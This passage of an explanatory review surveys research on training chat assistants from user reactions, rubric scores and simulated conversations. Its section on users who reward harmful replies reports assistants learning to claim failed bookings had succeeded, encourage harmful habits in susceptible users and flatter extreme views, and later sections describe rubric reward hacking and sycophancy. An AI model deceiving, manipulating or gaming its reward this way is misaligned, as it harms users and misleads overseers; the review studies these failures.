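|---|---|---|
| First response | d(M_1, U_1) | The first reply missed the point |
| Repetition | Largest value of 1 − d(M_i, M_j) | The assistant nearly repeated itself |
| Volatility | Average of d(T_i, T_(i−1)) | The subject kept changing abruptly |
| Drift | d(average of all T_i, G) | The conversation strayed from the goal |
| Trend in relevance | Slope of d(M_i, U_i) over time | Replies fitted the user's messages less and less |

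Other features use only timing, such as the median pause between turns. TRACE discards most of the content of the text but still needs the text to compute the embeddings.

Gooding and Grefenstette trained a model to predict users' ratings of conversations from TRACE's features. They used about 2,100 conversations, averaging 8.7 turns, that users had rated from 1 to 5, and tested the model on users whose conversations were not in the training data. Given two conversations with different ratings, the model picked the higher-rated one 68.20% of the time. A language model given the transcripts reached 70.04%, which was not significantly better, and a hybrid of the two reached 80.17%.

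The researchers conclude that the two signals are "fundamentally orthogonal". Both track satisfaction, so they cannot be completely independent, but they might make their mistakes independently. If they did, exactly one of them would be right in

0.682 × 0.300 + 0.318 × 0.700 = 0.427

or 42.7% of pairs. The paper reports that they made different predictions in 38.7%. If there were no ties, that implies a correlation of about 0.09 between one being right and the other being right, where 0 would mean independent mistakes. Their mistakes therefore overlapped only slightly.

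That doesn't establish that the course of a conversation and its content are separate sources of information. TRACE also had timing data and a model trained on users' ratings, while the transcript reader had only the transcript and a prompt. The transcript reader gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, so it probably produced many ties. The paper doesn't explain how it scored ties, and TRACE's finer scores could have improved the hybrid partly by breaking them. A fairer test would be to train a model on the transcripts, timing and ratings, then check whether adding TRACE's features improved its predictions.

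Users were also less satisfied when the assistant gave two very similar replies, a fault that a comparison of final replies can easily miss. Ratings were about 0.08 points lower for each extra turn, which conflicts with the idea that people keep talking because they are satisfied. Gooding and Grefenstette did not train an assistant on TRACE's score, so it is unclear whether that would improve conversations or just teach an assistant to disguise its repetition.

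### Corrections and complaints in chat logs

Corrections, which Shaikh and colleagues counted as signs of misunderstanding, are more explicit feedback than the length of a message. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), one researcher searched 300 public chatbot conversations and found 101 pieces of feedback. Users repeated or reworded their request 37 times, pointed out an error 31 times, asked for missing detail 24 times and expressed approval only nine times.

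A language model was much less reliable at finding this feedback, and only 58 of the 134 passages it flagged were correct. Don-Yehiya and colleagues still ran it on a much larger set of chats and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 8,400 replies that users had apparently praised. GPT-4 rated the fine-tuned model above the original in 78% of comparisons. But fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen chats gave 75%, so most of the benefit came from training on chats of any kind.

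In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to train models on what users' complaints asked for. GPT-4o-mini rewrote replies that users had criticised, either with the complaint in view or from scratch. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on each kind of rewrite, using two collections of chats. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations, rewrites made with the complaint in view gave better results than rewrites from scratch in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, they gave worse results in all four, and in one case the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

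Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to infer unspoken wishes may make it follow detailed instructions less closely. In one of their examples, a user receives a plot and then asks the assistant to label the y-axis. Training on a rewrite that adds the label to the first reply teaches the model to guess what this user will want. When the missing detail affects the whole task, it might be better to teach the model to ask a clarifying question, but this method never does.

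Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used similar rewrites for preference training, applying DPO with each rewrite preferred over the original reply. Average accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The feedback in that test came from simulated users, who pointed to mistakes that human annotators had already located, so it was much cleaner than ordinary complaints.

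Jin and colleagues found filtering essential for real chats, and discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. This removes harmful suggestions from users but also reintroduces the reward model's biases. If the reward model gives questions lower scores or long replies higher ones, the filter can discard a rewrite that asks a question or is shorter, even when the user wanted that.

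Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained the reward model itself on users' reactions. They sorted 186,000 replies into four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and trained a model to estimate the probability that a reply's level y exceeds each of the first three. The score is the expected level:

score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

The larger of their two models was right 69.7% of the time on a hard test of whether attractive style distracts a reward model from the correct answer, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. This is some evidence that users' reactions expose errors that raters miss. However, the new models were built on Qwen3, which is newer than the language models behind the other eight, and they did worse than most of the conventional models on a broader test.

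Users also complain when an assistant is right to refuse. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about one in 325 of the final examples. The correction raised the rate at which their smaller model preferred proper refusals of sensitive requests from 28.5% to 90.4%, but it lowered accuracy in preferring helpful answers to harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%. Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise chatbots for complying with inappropriate requests.

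### What silence means

Most reactions contain no explicit verdict. Peng and colleagues used a language model to classify users' follow-up messages and found 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Researchers also interpret similar behaviour in opposite ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a request for missing detail as mild criticism, while Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) instructs the model to count moving on to the next stage as positive, but to lean towards negative when a message sounds neutral.

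A user who stops writing is harder still to interpret, because she may have what she needs or may have given up. Let s be the share of users who are satisfied, a the chance that a satisfied user leaves, and b the chance that a dissatisfied one does. Then

P(satisfied | left) = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Whether a user's leaving suggests satisfaction or dissatisfaction depends on the kind of conversation. In a hypothetical example, suppose 70% of users are satisfied. When people want a single fact, 80% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied ones might leave after the answer, so leaving raises the probability that a user is satisfied to 86%. In a casual chat, 20% of satisfied users and 60% of dissatisfied ones might leave at a given point, so leaving lowers that probability to 44%. A rule that treats every departure as failure, as one of the BlenderBot signals did, would therefore be a misleading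 signal for training an assistant that mostly answers factual questions.

Politeness also makes users' reactions harder to interpret. In one conversation from the TRACE study, the assistant named the wrong television episode, apologised repeatedly and never found the right one. The user ended with "Thanks for talking to me", which a program searching for praise could record as success.

A lack of complaints also doesn't mean that replies were good. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite an older sample of 100 conversations in which annotators found 48 errors but only 11 cases of critical feedback. Users can't object to what they don't notice, so their reactions may help with misunderstandings and lost instructions but are much less likely to expose a confident false claim or flattery.

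### Users who reward harmful replies

Explicit ratings avoid some of this ambiguity, and companies do train on them, as OpenAI did for its GPT-4o update in 2025. But an assistant can also earn good ratings by influencing the person who gives them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using other language models to play the users and supply the ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B over several rounds with KTO, a form of preference training that learns from single replies marked good or bad.

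Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted approval and to agree with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it often claimed success, because users could not see the error and rated bad news poorly. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In a counselling setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to encourage those users and treated the rest normally. A simple calculation explains why rarity gave no protection. Suppose harmful encouragement gains g in ratings from a susceptible user and loses l from anyone else. The average change in reward is

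0.02g − 0.98l if the assistant encourages everyone

0.02g if it encourages only susceptible users

The first is positive only if g is more than 49 times l, but the second is positive whenever g is positive. The assistant only needs some clue about who is susceptible. Here the clue was a description of the user's character, and the result persisted when the description no longer called the user gullible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests with user profiles showed that real assistants can also adapt to such information, though those tests measured sycophancy, not manipulation.

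Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing in standard safety data did little in the counselling setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of their trips. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often changed little, and they didn't change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. Developers who rely on average scores could therefore miss the problem.

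The experiment shows what training can do with such feedback, but it doesn't measure how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues designed the susceptible users to reward harmful replies, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. Cheng and colleagues' later finding that people prefer sycophantic advice makes it more plausible that some real users would reward harmful replies. The simulated conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. With up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly beyond its level in the shorter conversations.

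## Scoring separate criteria and whole conversations

Users react to a reply as a whole, so developers have to guess what pleased or annoyed them. Having raters score specific qualities separately reduces the guesswork, because a reply can then lose marks for failing to ask a question even if the rest is good. Developers can also wait to judge a reply until they see how the conversation continued or what the user did with the advice.

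### A score for each quality

Researchers call separate judgments on each criterion fine-grained feedback. In *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), two groups of crowdworkers and two language models scored replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. In one example, a user asks how to get rid of the smell in gym shoes. One reply gives two suggestions and the other gives seven with details. A rater could reasonably prefer either, but separate scores would record that the first is more concise and the second more complete.

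Evaluators still disagreed after the qualities were named, most of all about conciseness and understandability. Correlations between pairs of evaluators ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. GPT-4's scores for individual replies correlated with those of the two human groups at 0.56 and 0.66, but its averages over whole sets of prompts correlated at 0.90 and 0.85. Averages are good enough for comparing models, but training relies on the scores of individual replies. Human scores are also expensive, at $0.76 plus fees for two people to assess one reply.

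Rubrics simplify the task by breaking quality into yes-or-no criteria. An LLM judge checks each criterion, and the reward is

reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, presents such rewards as a supplement to programs that check answers and as a way to train models on tasks where no program can.

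*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B in this way on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. These labels had weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. With one essential, one important and one optional criterion, a reply that missed only the important one would score 1.3/2, or 0.65. Another version, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues note that fixed weights "can be brittle".

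They also compared training methods on HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors. They trained on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric versions in this table used the single mark.

| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Overall mark from a judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
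| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Judging with rubrics worked much better than giving an overall mark unaided, but giving the judge a reference answer instead of a rubric produced about two-thirds of the largest improvement. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric version "significantly surpasses" the judge with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points.

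In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria written for each question. The lists of dialogue faults from research on casual conversation are also general, so developers might have to adapt them to each conversation. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies in both training and the main tests, so if the trained model had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's grading mistakes, this could have raised its test scores.

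### Choosing the weights

Suppose a user makes a request with two possible meanings. Reply A answers one of them thoroughly and scores 0.9 for content and 0 for asking a needed question. Reply B gives a shorter answer and asks which meaning the user intended, so it scores 0.8 and 1. If the question has weight w and content has the remaining weight, the totals are

A = 0.9(1 − w)

B = 0.8(1 − w) + w

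B wins when w is greater than 0.1(1 − w), that is, when w is above 1/11, or about 0.09. The method doesn't determine whether w should be 0.05 or 0.2, which is a value judgment about how bad a wrong guess is compared with a small loss of content. Developers could estimate w from raters' choices, but if raters prefer guesses that look complete, the estimate will be low and training will bring back the fault that the separate score was meant to correct.

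Weights close to this threshold are in use. *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests assistants that use software tools, weights correctness at 0.30, consistency, relevance and efficiency at 0.20 each, and adaptability, which includes handling unclear requests, at 0.10. If the other four qualities count as content, B beats A by 0.82 to 0.81. But the *ToolTurns* judge scores each quality in steps of 0.25, and if it gave B's question 0.75 instead of 1, A would win by 0.81 to 0.795. *ToolTurns* only evaluates assistants, but in training, a one-step difference could determine whether the assistant learned to ask about unclear requests.

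A criterion's definition matters as much as its weight. In *SpeakRL* (2025), one part of the reward comes from a judge that gives 1 for a good clarifying question and 0 for a poor one or none. A model trained on that score alone would learn to ask every user a question, even when the user had already been clear.

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) tied the reward to the missing information. They took questions with known answers, removed important details and listed what they had removed. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain became one about "a patient" with chest pain. An LLM judge played the user and revealed only what the assistant asked for.

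| What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers when it should still be asking | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them at once | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct final answer | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

Zhao and colleagues report that training with these rewards improved both accuracy and the choice of questions. They set the values by hand, and such choices can have unintended effects. For example, if developers added up the rewards over a conversation, the assistant could learn to drag out its questions, because asking about two missing details in separate turns would earn 1.6, while asking about both at once would earn 1.0.

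### Several rewards for spoken dialogue

Developers can also train on a separate set of preferences for each quality. Arora, Tian and colleagues did this for a voice assistant in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), using recorded telephone conversations. Their system produced ten candidate replies at each turn. An LLM judge picked out good and bad wording, and other programs chose between recordings by how natural they sounded, how easy they were to transcribe and how closely their emotion matched that of the human speaker in the original call. The recordings being compared had the same words, which ensured that they differed in the quality being judged. Ordinary preference data often fail to ensure this.

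The researchers then applied DPO, either to the preferences for one quality or to all four sets together.

| Quality | Before | Trained on that quality alone | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (judge's mark, 0–10) | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Naturalness of the voice (higher is better) | 2.16 | 3.06 | 2.85 |
| Words transcribed wrongly | 6.1% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Emotional match (average rank of five systems, lower is better) | 2.29 | 1.98 | 3.00 |

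Training on all four qualities improved the first three but made the emotional match worse than before training. Arora and colleagues suggest that the reward for wording favoured safe, generic replies, which are less expressive. The dataset sizes may also have unintentionally given emotion less weight, since only 13% of the preference pairs concerned it, compared with 37% for ease of transcription. The evaluation was entirely automatic, so it is unclear whether listeners would have noticed the improvements or the loss.

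Some developers avoid absolute scores. The reward model in the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares each spoken reply with a reference reply, sometimes using a rubric. Its developers argue that many aspects of a conversation are hard to rate consistently on a single scale.

### Meeting the rubric without giving a better answer

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether higher rubric scores mean better replies. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and had three stronger models check them. They calculated

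exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reject / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the reply met only some of the criterion's requirements.

The rubrics were incomplete, so a better judge did not solve the whole problem. The three stronger models compared medical replies from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

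The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% checked that claims were true or that the reply avoided a fault. A model could therefore raise its score by writing more. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and each version was trained only once. No people compared the replies, and human raters who like long answers might have agreed with the rubrics.

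The same imbalance could distort training for conversation. A rubric can easily reward an assistant for asking a question, but the assistant might then tack one onto a long guess. Developers also have to list repetition, flattery and drifting off topic as things to avoid, and give them enough weight.

Researchers are testing several remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list. The paper checks for exploitation by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger model from another family, though it acknowledges that the stronger model can be wrong too.

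Weak judges remain common partly because they cost less to run. Mahmoud and colleagues say GPT-OSS-120B is much more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending only about $12 on judging for 50 training steps. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined, and a check with a second judge was inconclusive.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

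Even a good rubric applied to a single reply can't measure whether a question helped later on. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score a reply by simulating what follows it:

1. The assistant writes alternative replies to the same conversation.
2. GPT-4o-mini, playing a user with a particular goal, continues the conversation from each reply for a few turns.
3. A program or an LLM judge scores each of the resulting conversations.
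4. The average score of the conversations that follow a reply becomes that reply's reward.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to write replies with high rewards, for example by using DPO on pairs of better and worse replies.

The score of a conversation is

R = success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

Success measures whether the user achieved the goal, for example whether a program passed its tests. The middle term, weighted by λ, penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write. An LLM judge scores engagement from 0 to 1.

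In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A immediately supplied a program that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Reply B first asked about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred A because it looked more complete. A test of the program alone gave both replies zero, since A was wrong and B contained no program. After simulating two or three more turns, the method scored B much higher because its question led to a correct program.

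The formula still contains value judgments. If success is also scored from 0 to 1, a fully engaging conversation that fails gets the same score as an equally long one that succeeds but isn't engaging at all. An assistant could also raise its engagement score by flattering users as well as by asking useful questions.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the original model and with a version they instructed to ask questions. The table shows results for one of their four trained versions, which used DPO on newly generated conversations.

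| Task | Original model | Instructed to ask | Trained on simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documents (similarity to the target text) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming (tests passed) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% is the average relative gain over the instructed model. The absolute gains were between 1.8 and 4 points. If the maths test used all 200 selected problems, training raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 33, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing, so the assistant may partly have learned to work with that simulated user.

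A separate comparison gives better evidence for considering later turns when scoring a reply. On the document task, rewards based only on the immediate reply produced worse results, even when they included success, length and engagement. Simulating two further turns gave a good balance between performance and computation.

Real users liked the trained assistant too. Wu and colleagues had 201 people each write a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Users of the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model. Ratings of the trained assistant rose as the conversation went on, while ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

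This result is more convincing than the simulated ones because the users were people. However, they rated their own documents, and nobody else checked the quality. Satisfaction can be misleading here, since Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions made people both more satisfied and more willing to accept faulty replies. Simulated users may also be more patient than real ones. One participant complained that the trained assistant had asked for information they had already given.

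The trained assistant also asked too many questions in a setting it hadn't trained for. After training on programming, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions in a general question-answering test, up from 16.3%. But the share of clear questions that it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%. If both mistakes matter equally and p is the share of questions that are ambiguous, training helps when

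0.528p + 0.723(1 − p) > 0.163p + 0.904(1 − p)

This is true when p is above about 0.33. If fewer than a third of users' questions are ambiguous, the original model makes the right choice more often.

### Feedback after the consequences

A conversation can also end well and still lead the user to a bad decision. When customers rate an assistant before using what they bought, they are partly predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues removed the benefit of false promises in their simulated shop by showing the customer the outcome before asking for a rating, since a promise couldn't change whether the product had the feature the customer needed.

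They then tested the trained assistants with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked an assistant about three products before deciding whether to buy one. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could then return the product.

| Outcome | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on later ratings |
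|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two assistants almost the same rating at first, although one led to far worse purchases. More ratings, or more careful ones, probably wouldn't have helped at that point because participants lacked the information they needed.

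But the shop was an easy case, because its table of features made the outcome easy to simulate and the participants were following set requirements, not spending their own money. Simulating how a friend would react to an apology is much harder. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no incentive to mislead, because the simulated outcome does not depend on the assistant's claims. But the assistant could still learn to give bad advice from a simulation that is consistently wrong.

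### People's ratings of whole conversations

Developers can avoid simulated judgments by asking people to rate entire conversations. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 32,459 sets of human preferences on conversations combining text and images. Raters first judged individual turns on four qualities, including whether a reply fitted the conversation so far. They then judged the whole conversation on five others, such as awareness of context, completeness and whether the assistant had recognised the crucial steps. The researchers found that individual replies could score well while the conversation drifted from what the user wanted.

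AI raters agreed with people about 60% of the time on individual turns and markedly less on whole conversations. Reward models also learned preferences about turns better than preferences about whole conversations. One difficulty is that a low score for a long conversation doesn't show which reply spoiled it. AI systems had also written both sides of the conversations, so the raters were judging exchanges they hadn't taken part in.

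The four methods could expose different faults, provided that the candidate replies vary enough:

| Method | Faults it could bring into view | Faults it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate criteria | Missing questions, contradictions, repetition and other listed faults | Anything not on the list, and false claims that the judge can't check |
| Simulated later turns | Wrong guesses, early answers, unnecessary length | Faults that a simulated user tolerates but a person would not |
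| Feedback after consequences | False or overconfident claims that lead to bad decisions | Harm that appears late or is hard to simulate |
| Ratings of whole conversations | Drift, forgotten instructions, repeated tactics | Errors that raters can't detect |

Sycophancy remains difficult for all four. A rubric can penalise it, but the judge must decide when agreement is unwarranted, and users may enjoy flattery throughout a conversation. Training on later feedback made little difference on a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better. The base model that Liang and colleagues used scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings in the simulated shop raised the score to 0.700, while training on later ratings lowered it to 0.667.
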